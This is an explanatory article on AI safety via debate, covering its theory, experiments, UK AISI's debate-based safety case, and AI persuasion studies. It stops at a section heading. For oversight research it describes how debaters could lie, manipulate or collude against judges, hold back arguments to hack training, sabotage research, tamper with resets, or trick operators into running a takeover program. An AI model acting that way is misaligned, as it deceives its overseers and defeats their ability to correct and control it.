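# Which questions can AI debate answer safely, and how to tell

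## What is debate, and what would make it safe for a question?

AI safety via debate, or debate, is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more, or can work out more, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. The hope is that each system will expose the other's errors, so that the judge can recognise a right answer without being able to find it alone. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018 while at OpenAI, and researchers have since developed the theory and run experiments on it.

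Researchers still disagree about which questions debate can answer safely. It may be trustworthy for some questions and dangerous for others, with many uncertain cases in between, so anyone using it needs a way to tell which kind of question they have before relying on an answer.

### Why train AI systems to argue?

Developers often train an AI system by having people judge what it did and adjusting it to earn more approval. This works only if people can tell good work from bad. OpenAI's plain-language announcement of debate, *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives two cases where they might not be able to: an agent working in computer security and an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots.

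*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. In the easiest cases, such as labelling an image, a person can do the task and the system can imitate them. In harder cases, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, the person can't do the task but can recognise success. In still harder cases, the person would miss a subtle flaw in the work but could confirm it once somebody pointed it out. But the criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply to it. Continuing this process leads to a debate, in which each side can attack whatever the other has just said.

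*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020) compares the problem to that of non-experts trying to reward experts for helpful answers. If there is a reliable way to do this, a similar mechanism could train machines whose work nobody can evaluate directly. If there isn't, training superhuman systems on open-ended tasks will probably be difficult too.

### The game

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads all of this and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

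Each debater in this game picks its own answer, whereas a lawyer or a member of a school debating team has to defend an assigned side. In their experiments, Irving and colleagues assign one player to lie, but only to test whether the honest player would win.

*AI safety via debate* illustrates the mechanism with a game for people. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The players can lie, but each may also show the judge one pixel of the photograph during the game, and they cannot fake it. Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice says so, and says that the centre of a small, thin rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, cannot agree that it is an eye, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The argument narrows until they disagree about a single pixel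 for which Bob has no plausible story. Alice reveals that pixel, and the judge can settle a question about the whole photograph by checking one point in it.

A complete justification for an answer would be a tree in which every argument branches into the possible replies to it. For a hard question, the tree is far too large to read. A debate follows one path through it. If both debaters are strong, the loser has chosen the most promising line of attack, so its failure is evidence that the unexplored lines would fail too. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

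"AI safety via debate" also gives a mathematical version, in which the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In a debate of two statements about a question q, the first debater wins with best play if there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the verdict H(q, x, y) is "yes". Longer debates add further alternations of "there is" and "for every". With polynomially many turns and perfect play on both sides, such a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Without debaters, the same judge could settle only the problems in P, those that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve unaided. If a single system supplied answers with evidence that H could check, the judge could settle problems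 in the class NP.

This result shows a good deal about what a limited judge could do in principle, but much less about any system someone might build. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) objects that the original framework assumes an honest debater able to simulate deterministic AI systems for an exponential number of steps, which limits where it applies.

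Irving and colleagues argue that rewarding both debaters when both seem honest would weaken debate. Nobody has a definition of honesty to check the debaters against. Two systems that share a reward could settle on lies that are consistent with each other, and neither would have a reason to expose the other.

### Answers without a debate

In the original proposal, debates take place during training. The system debates against itself, much as programs have learned Go by self-play, and the verdicts serve as its reward. Because human time is expensive, a second model can learn to predict human judges' verdicts and take over most of the judging. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate, though it could still simulate debates to strengthen its answers.

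The person who acts on an AI's answer may never see an argument against it, so any protection they have comes from the verdicts judges gave during training. If judges regularly fell for a certain kind of bad argument, the system will have learned to give the bad answers that such arguments support.

One could also run a live debate over each question and take the winning answer, and writers have not always said which use they mean. In April 2024, the alignment researcher Vojtěch Kovařík was still asking "What is the purpose and application of AI Debate?" Both uses require telling the questions debate can answer safely from those it can't, but with a live debate the user can at least read the transcript.

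### Lying and refuting

Debate rests on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible at the game's Nash equilibria, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. They also hope that self-play will find something close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

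They consider it an empirical question whether the claim is true in a particular setting, and their own evidence was slight. They had played the cat-and-dog game informally, and the honest player usually won. They also ran a machine version on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier named a digit correctly 59.4% of the time when shown six of its non-black pixels at random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if the liar could change its claim during the game.

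Pixels are unusually favorable evidence for debate because nobody can forge them, and a classifier has no political opinions or wishful thoughts. Even so, the lies that succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9. A 5 passed easily for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the rules caused this. Players could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest player could not point to a black spot where an 8 would have been white. Even within a single simple task, then, how easily a lie succeeds can depend on which lie it is and on what the honest player is able to show.

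Human judges also bring their own problems. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, whatever the logic, and a chain of steps can be too long or too technical for them to follow. OpenAI conceded that people might be too biased or not smart enough to judge well, even after the debaters had reduced their dispute to its simplest facts. It also conceded that debate is not guaranteed to arrive at correct statements.

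Irving and colleagues wrote that if people judge some questions better than others, it may be enough to know which ones people cannot judge with confidence. They also wanted to know how debate fails on questions beyond the judge's ability. A debater might admit that the question is too hard and successfully defend that admission, which would be fine, or might mislead the judge, which they thought could be disastrous.

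### Three meanings of "safe"

People who call debate safe for a question may mean that the true answer wins. A debate is truth-promoting when the best strategy for both debaters is to give the true answer. Kovařík explained that when he wrote a definition of this kind, he was picturing someone who starts out unsure, becomes fully convinced by the debate and then acts on the result. Truth matters so much in this case because nothing checks the verdict before the person acts on it.

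They may mean instead that acting on the answer does no serious harm. A debate can be wrong fairly often on small matters, such as which film to watch, without much damage. It can also be truth-promoting and still produce an answer that nobody should act on, such as accurate instructions for making a poison.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 paper from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers whether an AI's answers are true separately from whether wrong answers would do harm. It outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument requires that the agent is good at the debate game, that skill at the game implies the agent is mostly honest, and that this honesty lasts through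 deployment. It also requires that the setting where the agent works can tolerate some errors. The paper therefore limits its conclusion to low-stakes contexts, where a small number of wrong answers can't do serious harm. Even there, the conclusion depends on open research problems.

"Safe" can also mean that holding the debate does no harm, whatever the answer is and whether or not anyone acts on it. Michael Cohen, in *The “AI Debate” Debate* (2020), worried that a debater could gain by tricking the human operator into running a program that would seize control, replace the operator with someone else and declare that debater the winner. Kovařík warned against routinely holding debates in which an AI explains to people how to think about something.

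### Sorting questions into classes

Kovařík first sorted questions into safe, unsafe and uncertain in a post published on 3 July 2020. He spends most of the post defending the zero-sum rule. He imagines a debater who has found a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its rival's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, with a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if confusing the judge leads to a draw. But if the rules penalise both sides for an inconclusive debate, it does better to keep quiet, so the judge doesn't learn about the flaw.

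Kovařík thought debate would be safer than rewarding one system for answers people like, since a debater that gives an obviously flawed answer will lose. But he did not think debate was safe for every question. For example, he was not sure that a debate in the Middle Ages on whether the Earth goes round the Sun would have produced the right answer. He expected one class of questions on which debate is definitely safe, another on which it is unsafe, and a third that mixes safe and unsafe questions which people cannot reliably tell apart. He advised looking for the largest class for which there are strong reasons, ideally a proof, to believe debate is safe, and allowing debate only on questions in that class.

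A comment under the post, replying to a request for examples, gives two axes for sorting questions. One is the impact of the answer, meaning the good or harm that follows when people act on it. The other is the chance that the answer is bad, which the commenter tied mainly to how far people can trust their own judgement on that kind of question. The axes are independent, because people may judge well or badly on a question whatever its impact. The commenter thought it was true but almost a cheat to say that low-impact questions are safer, and found the chance of a bad answer more interesting.

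The commenter thought mathematical proofs were a likely source of safe questions, the future of the universe and the best place for a holiday were very likely unsafe, and a reasonable way of curing cancer was perhaps somewhere in between. Irving and colleagues had used the holiday question to show how debate works. These classifications are intuitions, and the commenter did not measure impact or judgement for any of the questions and said the idea was not yet worked out in much detail.

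The scheme also assumes that nobody manipulates the judge. The commenter guessed that manipulation would be harder if the debaters had to stay on topic, and harder still if they could answer only with mathematical proofs. Apart from manipulation, the risk depends on how likely a bad answer is and how much damage it would do. The commenter didn't specify how reliable debate would need to be for a question of a given impact.

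## How do an answer's impact and the judge's reliability combine?

How reliable a debate has to be depends on how much people gain by acting on a right answer and lose by acting on a wrong one. A simple model makes this relationship precise. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding from the debate literature.

Suppose that acting on a right answer is worth B, acting on a wrong answer costs L, and not using debate at all is worth 0. If debate has an error rate of p, acting on its answers is worth (1 − p)B − pL per question on average. This is positive when

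p < B / (B + L).

Only the ratio of L to B matters.

| Cost of acting on a wrong answer | Debate pays if its error rate is below |
|---|---|
| L = B | 50% |
| L = 7.3B | about 12% |
| L = 99B | 1% |
| L = 1,000,000B | about one in a million |

In one debate experiment, human judges were right 88% of the time and wrong 12% of the time. At that accuracy, debate is worth using only if a wrong answer does less than about 7.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Choosing a restaurant probably meets that condition, but a medical decision doesn't if a mistake would do a hundred times as much harm as a correct answer would do good.

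The value of 0 stands for leaving the question alone, which isn't always possible. A doctor, for example, has to treat the patient somehow. Suppose she would otherwise rely on her own judgement, with an error rate of q. The gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one are the same whichever guide she uses, so debate is the better guide whenever p is smaller than q, however large L is. A debate may therefore be too unreliable to justify a risky new action but still be the best guide to a decision that somebody has to make anyway.

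### Random errors and aimed errors

The 2020 comment that proposed sorting questions by impact and by the chance of a bad answer treated the two as independent. The formula does the same, since it applies one error rate to every question in a class. This is reasonable if errors are random, but not if something makes them more likely on the questions where they do the most harm.

Suppose debate answers 1,000 questions and gets ten wrong, an error rate of 1%. A wrong answer does 1 unit of harm on 990 of the questions and 1,000 units on the other ten. The ten errors do about 110 units of harm in expectation if they fall at random, but 10,000 if they all fall on the ten high-impact questions. Measuring only the error rate would not distinguish these cases.

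In general, the expected loss per question is

E[pL] = E[p] · E[L] + Cov(p, L),

where p and L now vary from question to question. The covariance, the last term, is positive when errors are more likely on costly questions. It is negative when errors mostly fall on cheap ones, as they might if judges take more care over important matters. If all ten errors in the example fell on cheap questions, they would cost only 10.

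An AI system that deliberately behaved badly only where nobody would catch it could produce a large positive covariance. But errors can also become concentrated where they are dangerous without any such intention. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. If important questions also tend to be hard to judge, the remaining errors will tend to be serious.

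The debaters also influence which questions reach the judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, starts by assuming that judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. However, the error rate depends on the mix of questions. People might correctly judge 99% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but if trained debaters mostly brought them questions from the other 1%, they would be wrong most of the time.

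The post proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the judge on up to a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, the defender could then win only with an argument that survives errors on any such fraction. According to the post, this is less certain for debaters with realistic limits, and the rule still depends on measuring ε over the right mix of questions.

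### Errors that arrive together

Suppose judges accept a false answer in 10% of debates, and a user acts on an answer only if it is accepted in three debates in a row. If the judges' errors are independent, only 0.1% of false answers get through. If all three judgments fail for the same reason, such as a bias that every judge shares, 10% get through, the same as with a single debate.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to have many errors in common, because copies of a model share weights and training data, and human reviewers share biases. They imagine ten research papers, each giving evidence that a new AI agent is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. Together the papers look convincing, but they could all fail at once if they assume the same wrong theory of how such agents behave. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate methods have no satisfactory way to combine such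 evidence.

An answer's impact also depends on how many people act on it, so a question that is low-impact for each user can be high-impact for a system that answers it for everyone. An error that costs one person ten dollars costs ten million dollars if a million people act on it. The gain from a right answer grows as well, so the break-even error rate may not change. But when a million users rely on the same answer, one error harms them all at once, whereas most of them would do well if their answers were independent. Some losses also grow faster than the number of users. A bank can easily absorb one person withdrawing their savings on bad advice, but it could fail if a million people did.

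### Low-stakes alignment

When people can correct errors in time, they can worry less about which decisions are wrong. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Then only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system.

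This condition is demanding. It requires, for example, that no AI system in the world can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people. If a system tries, its developers must be able to change its behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

Christiano wanted to isolate one part of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. In a low-stakes setting, developers can train a system on the decisions that come up, without anticipating every dangerous one. The system may behave badly for a while when circumstances change, but it will do little harm before retraining corrects it. The main remaining difficulty is finding an objective that gives the right decisions high scores.

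His formal version uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the largest difference that any one decision can make to the expected outcome, provided the system behaves well afterwards. The other, k, is the delay before the system can learn from a decision, counted in decisions. Over T decisions, the aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always behaves as intended, within a constant multiple of

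ρk√T.

The total grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the loss per decision shrinks. If ρ is 1, k is 10 and the constant is 1, the limit on the total is 1,000 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. After a million decisions it is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision.

Average behaviour is enough here because the gap between the actual system and an aligned one is the sum of the losses from each decision. If the actual system makes the first decision and the aligned system makes the rest, the result differs from a fully aligned history by the loss from that one decision, which can't exceed ρ. Letting the actual system also make the second decision, then the third, and so on, adds the loss from each decision in turn until it makes them all. Training that keeps the average loss per decision low therefore also keeps the total low.

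One gap in the argument is that it assumes a perfect objective. Another is that stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, has a guarantee of this form only for convex problems, in which every local minimum is also a global one. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano gives only informal reasons to expect similar behaviour. The limit is also useless if ρk is as large as everything at stake, because a system could then lose it all before anyone retrained it.

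Christiano also thought that low-stakes decisions could add up to harm. He imagined a world in which every big change must happen in small steps over thousands of days. AI could still do great damage there if people didn't understand the steps, and things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces".

### The debate safety case

The 2025 safety case from UK AISI applies this idea to debate. It describes an AI agent that does research in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a question about AI research that doesn't involve value judgements. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, on a task that would take people one to two weeks. It then returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

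These choices limit the risk before training begins. Isolating the datacentre limits the damage an error can do, and restricting the subject keeps the agent to questions on which UK AISI expects people to have fewer systematic biases. The case depends on the four earlier claims, which UK AISI states more precisely as error rates. If training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play, the system should err at most a small fraction ε′ of the time. During deployment, its error rate should not exceed a somewhat larger fraction, ε, and a system with that error rate should be unable to cause unacceptable outcomes.

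The claim about mistakes covers the judge's reliability, and the claim about outcomes covers the impact of an answer. The claims about good play and deployment are meant to ensure that the system's error rate in use matches the one from the theory.

#### From good play to true answers

Developers can check whether the debaters' results have stopped improving, but a debater might still be holding back. For example, it could avoid using a strong counterargument during training so that training never reinforces that argument. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking. Developers could test for it by freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. UK AISI says nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking robustly, and calls this a major gap.

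Even perfectly played debate is useful only if it leads to true answers. Nobody can check most of the answers directly, so the safety case compares debate with an imaginary procedure in which a judge assesses every branch of the tree of arguments. Debate has to reach nearly the same answers with much less work, and the imaginary procedure has to produce mostly true answers, even with small errors.

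For this to work, judges must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they face in debates. UK AISI expects random mistakes to average out over training but worries about systematic ones, such as a shared bias that a debater could learn to exploit. Developers could test judges on mathematics questions with known answers, but good results there might not carry over to subjects without known answers.

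The plan also uses a model to simulate the human judges, which adds another source of error. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments in which people corrected their judgements after debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, while weaker language models did not. The models gave their own judgements rather than imitating particular people, so the experiments don't test the plan directly. They suggest, though, that developers shouldn't assume a model will respond to a debate as a person would.

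Another threat is obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate. To deal with them, UK AISI relied on a method that was still forthcoming. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) later described it. One debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The first debater must then identify a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If the argument is obfuscated, the second debater can give low estimates, and the first won't be able to show that any of them is unreasonable.

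Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest second debater can win on average, using computation comparable to its opponent's. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The method rejects some correct arguments because it can't distinguish them from false ones when small changes in the estimates would change the conclusion. UK AISI regards this as a loss of usefulness rather than of safety.

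A guarantee that holds only on average over questions leaves room for aimed errors. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee for each question. Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and a debater asserts that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. An opponent who picks at random from the papers she counted has at least a one in four chance of finding one of these errors. If she instead asserts that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion, and her opponent can win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to such mistakes.

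The debate may have to break the chosen claim down again, and the chance of catching the lie falls each time. If that chance is one in four per round, it would be one in 64 after three rounds, and catching the lie 99% of the time would take about 300 repetitions. Li and colleagues' guarantee therefore no longer averages over questions, but their proof treats the human's final judgement as correct, so the guarantee doesn't help if people are systematically wrong about which papers are sound.

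#### From an error rate to an acceptable outcome

UK AISI proposes continuing to train the agent during deployment to keep its error rate down. Debates would assess every action it takes, and developers would retrain it at regular intervals. A separate version of the model would check each finished paper through several debates, and developers would use the paper only if it passed them all.

UK AISI then treats each remaining error as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it, since nobody knows where the judges fail. The system is still safe if sabotage requires some number Z of bad actions and the agent can't take that many in a single run. UK AISI proposes using the error rate and the number of actions to calculate whether it can.

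The result of that calculation depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run with an error rate of 0.1%, or one error per run on average, and that sabotage takes ten errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in ten million. If they come in groups of ten, one run in ten contains enough of them, even though the average error rate is the same, so the average alone can't rule out sabotage. Resetting the datacentre stops errors from building up across runs, but not from clustering within one. UK AISI adds that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same underlying system.

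If a single bad action were enough to cause the harmful outcome, that outcome would occur in about 63% of runs even if errors were independent. An average error rate that looks excellent in a low-stakes setting would then give almost no protection.

UK AISI also gives a version of its claim in terms of total loss, which it would limit to a constant multiple of

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The left-hand term is Christiano's. The added term covers mistakes that continue because the judges' feedback doesn't correct them, and it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With ρ at 1, k at 10 and ε′ at 1%, the two terms are equal after a million decisions, at 10,000 each. After 100 million, the left-hand term is 100,000 and the added term is a million. Retraining reduces the loss from adapting to new circumstances, but a persistent blind spot keeps causing the same loss per decision. That loss has to be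 tolerable for as long as the deployment lasts.

In a high-stakes setting, two of the four claims fail. The claim that the deployment tolerates errors is false by definition. The claim that the error rate stays low loses its support, because retraining after a disaster comes too late. A system that behaved well only during training could cause a disaster at its first opportunity.

UK AISI has some ideas for extending the argument, but says it is far from confident that they will work. The agent could propose many possible actions and have debates assess them before it carries any out. UK AISI also thinks people may make fewer mistakes where mistakes are more severe, which would make the covariance between error and loss negative.

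### What remains unproven

UK AISI says that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Its list of open problems begins with the debate method. Researchers need a method that defeats obfuscated arguments, that models can learn in realistic training, and that preferably doesn't have to reject delicate but correct arguments. The method should also stop debaters from changing a term's meaning between parts of an argument, and limit the damage from judges' systematic errors.

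The list also calls for experiments. Most earlier ones used a single reading-comprehension dataset and simple debates, so it isn't clear whether training reliably produces good play or how often obfuscated arguments would arise. The remaining problems are exploration hacking, high-stakes settings, and the step from honest answers to good behaviour. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows one way that step can fail. A debater can win with a correct answer and still choose among its arguments to pursue some other aim.

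The form of the argument is also open to objection. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares alignment safety cases with those in established safety-critical industries. It argues that alignment researchers tend to justify a system after building it, and give too little attention to using the safety case to reduce hazards throughout the system's life.

The most serious doubt may be whether AI research is a low-stakes setting. Buhl, Pfau and Irving, three of the four people who wrote the safety case, also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Bowkis, which considers a developer who uses AI-generated research to decide whether the next, more capable system is safe to deploy. A mistake in one study may do no harm while the study stays inside the company, and later work may correct it. But the datacentre limits only what the agent can do directly, not how people use its conclusions. If the mistake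 leads the developer to deploy a dangerous system, the correction could come too late.

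## Can a low-impact question still produce a dangerous debate?

Even a debate about which restaurant to visit could be dangerous, because a debater could do harm during the debate through what it gets the judge to do. This risk is separate from the harm of acting on a wrong answer, which would probably be no more than a bad meal. The 2020 comment that sorted questions by impact set this risk aside by assuming that nobody manipulates the judge.

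Judge manipulation means winning a debate by influencing the judge in ways unrelated to the merits of the answer. Often the result would only be a wrong verdict, which hardly matters if the question is about a restaurant. But some writers worry about much worse outcomes, which could follow from a debate on any question.

### Cohen's argument

In *The “AI Debate” Debate*, Michael Cohen worries that a debater could trick the operator into running a program that seizes control. This worry applies to any question, because the debater's reward depends on the verdict. A takeover would earn the debater the same reward whether the question was about restaurants or curing cancer.

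Cohen asked how far ahead an AI system would have to look before it became dangerous. He pictured a chatbot that prints words on a screen and reads what an operator types back. If it tried to influence only the next reply, he was fairly sure it would never make an argument dangerous enough to threaten humanity. If it tried to influence replies far into the future, he expected it to seize control of whatever produced them. He suggested starting with very short exchanges and slowly lengthening them until the system was just barely useful. But he agreed with a commenter that a chatbot limited to one word at a time would be useless, and nobody knows whether debates become useful before they become dangerous.

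Cohen did think the subject could matter. For example, a debate about how to stop bad actors from deploying dangerous AI might be particularly risky. A trivial subject may therefore give a debater less material to use, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

If the danger comes from holding the debate, the overall risk grows with the number of debates. Suppose, for illustration, that each debate has a one in 100,000 chance of ending in a takeover, independently of the others. Over 50,000 debates about restaurants, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 39%.

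### Enclosing the judge

Cohen's remedy is to put the judge in a sealed room and end the debate when the judge leaves. A debater might still persuade the judge to go out and run a program, but it would gain nothing, because the debate would be over before the program ran. Proposals to "box" an AI usually enclose the machine. Cohen objected that such a box has a giant hole, since the AI can still send information to the outside world through the people who read its output.

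The room removes the debater's motive for a takeover without removing its ability to attempt one. It wouldn't help if the debater had aims beyond the debate, or if somebody outside could change the result later. It also doesn't stop a debater from misleading the judge inside the room. Cohen was less worried about that, because he thought people could safely experiment with ways of judging once the debates posed no existential risk.

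### Would such an AI already be dangerous?

Paul Christiano replied that by the time an AI could easily kill people to win a debate, somebody else's AI would probably have killed them already to take their money. He argued that if people can't protect themselves from an AI in their own laboratory, under conditions they control, they probably can't protect themselves from the AI systems outside it. He thought Cohen's concern mattered mostly if one project had a very large lead or AI improved very rapidly.

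Christiano also doubted that debate could be safe without being competitive. Debate is competitive if its honest answers are about as good as those a malicious system could produce, and people would need answers that good to keep malicious systems under control.

Cohen thought it quite plausible that the top one or two projects could have a system capable of killing everyone months, or even more than a year, before anyone else came close. During that time, careful control of their own AI could determine the outcome. After further objections in the thread, he became less confident that there would be such a lead, but he still thought both scenarios, with and without a large lead, were plausible enough to need separate plans.

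Even if Christiano is right, asking a trivial question offers no protection. He attributes the danger to the AI's abilities rather than to anything special about debate, and those abilities don't depend on what people ask it.

### Short statements and an opponent

Irving and colleagues considered whether an AI could talk a person into doing something dangerous. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to be enough. If the rules keep statements short, a debater would need many of them, and its opponent could win by pointing out what it was doing. The debaters can also reveal a long answer in small parts, so one of them can warn the judge that it is harmful while most of it is still hidden.

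This defence works only if the opponent notices the attempt and explains it in time. Using two copies of the same system helps match the debaters' abilities, but manipulating a judge might still be easier than preventing it. Cohen compared the debaters to two equally good basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite sides. Their shots may collide and bounce away, but if both keep trying and the shot isn't too hard, one of them will probably score.

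Training could also leave the opponent unprepared. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies to expose, forget how to expose them. If one then returns to lying, the other loses for a while. The same could happen with manipulation. Debate is safer if the debaters never attempt manipulation, but it also needs to be able to correct a sudden attempt, because their behaviour may change.

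Developers might notice some successful manipulation from a pattern in the results, for instance if the debater who speaks first suddenly starts to win every time. But Irving and colleagues admit that this wouldn't help if the first successful attempt freed the AI from its developers' control.

The scoring can also encourage a losing debater to take risks. Suppose the debater has a 5% chance of winning honestly and a 20% chance of winning through manipulation. If only winning counts, manipulation is the better choice. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges could instead give scores between −1 and 1, with the opponent receiving the opposite score. If successful manipulation scored 1 and failed manipulation scored −1, the expected score from manipulating would be −0.6, worse than the −0.2 a debater might get for a narrow, honest defeat. Graded scores are harder for the judge to assign, and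 they deter manipulation only if failed attempts receive low ones.

### When both debaters can gain

An AI debater has a reason to expose its opponent's manipulation only if the debater loses when the manipulation succeeds. The zero-sum rule is meant to ensure that loss. Kovařík argued that any departure from this rule makes debaters weigh the benefit of exposing a flaw against the total reward they can share.

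A nominally zero-sum scoring rule may not be enough to keep a debate safe. Irving and colleagues point out that a debater could hack the system running the debate so that both sides win forever. The opponent could win the current debate by reporting the attempt, but it would also have something to gain by keeping quiet.

Debaters with exactly opposed aims could still cooperate if they disagreed about the facts. Kovařík gives the example of someone who wants to eat a piece of chocolate and an enemy who believes it is poisoned. Both are happy for the first person to eat it. Similarly, suppose each debater has a 50% chance of winning an ordinary debate, but they find a way to make the result depend on some outside event. If one believes this gives it a 70% chance of winning and the other believes its own chance is 60%, both prefer the new arrangement, even though they can't both be right. Kovařík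 thought using copies of the same AI would prevent most such cases, because copies should have the same beliefs unless they diverge during the debate.

He also thought the opponent shouldn't be responsible for every kind of safety. Developers must first make sure the debaters try to win only through what they say to the judge. If they need one AI to stop another from interfering with the equipment, he thought, they have already made a mistake. But they can reasonably rely on the opponent to prevent manipulation through words and expose bad answers.

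### How persuasive is AI?

Recent experiments give some idea of how well people resist a persuasive AI when nobody argues against it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. Each person talked either to a persuader, without knowing whether it was an AI or a human, or to an AI about a neutral subject. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for an assigned position on one of ten British policy issues, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

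On average, the AI systems moved people 13.9 points further towards the assigned position than the neutral conversations did. Their human rivals included world championship debaters, some of whom later practised against the AI that had beaten them. The researchers also tested AI systems limited to roughly the debaters' message length and speed.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
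|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points smaller |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points smaller |
| AI with limited length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points smaller |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | — |

The unrestricted AI also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

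These results partly support the case for short statements. With limits on length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, but it still moved people by roughly ten points. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't isolate the effect of shorter messages.

The limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did. People could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was 0.05.

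Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This drop does little to make debate safer, since a judge gives a verdict at the end of the conversation, before the effect has had time to fade.

### What an opponent might change

The experiments resemble consultancy, the setup usually compared with debate, where one AI argues for an assigned answer and nobody opposes it. They don't show how often a judge would choose a wrong answer after hearing both sides. Participants gave opinions on policy issues, so changing their minds wasn't necessarily a mistake, and nobody rewarded them for judging well. Giving part of a £1 bonus to charity is also not much like letting an AI take control of a computer. The results show that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people, but they are weak evidence for the takeover Cohen fears.

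Listeners may need help spotting false claims, and an opponent could provide it. There may be many errors to find. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg says that in an earlier study, the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* reports that the study involved nearly 77,000 participants and 91,000 conversations.

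An opponent limited to short statements couldn't answer 37 claims one by one, but in Irving and colleagues' version of debate, it can win by exposing a flaw in one argument. They concede that judges may find this rule unintuitive. A judge who sees one claim refuted may still believe a more emotionally convincing one that the opponent didn't address.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025) gives a small hint about how a second AI affects people. Participants talked with one AI that tried to persuade them while another supposedly listened alongside them. They changed their attitudes more when the second AI accepted the argument and less when it didn't. The study didn't test debate, because the second AI was a fellow listener rather than an opponent. But if people respond to debaters in the same way, an opponent that dishonestly conceded a point could do more harm than having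 no opponent. That is another reason to make sure the opponent can't gain by conceding.

### Restricting what debaters can say

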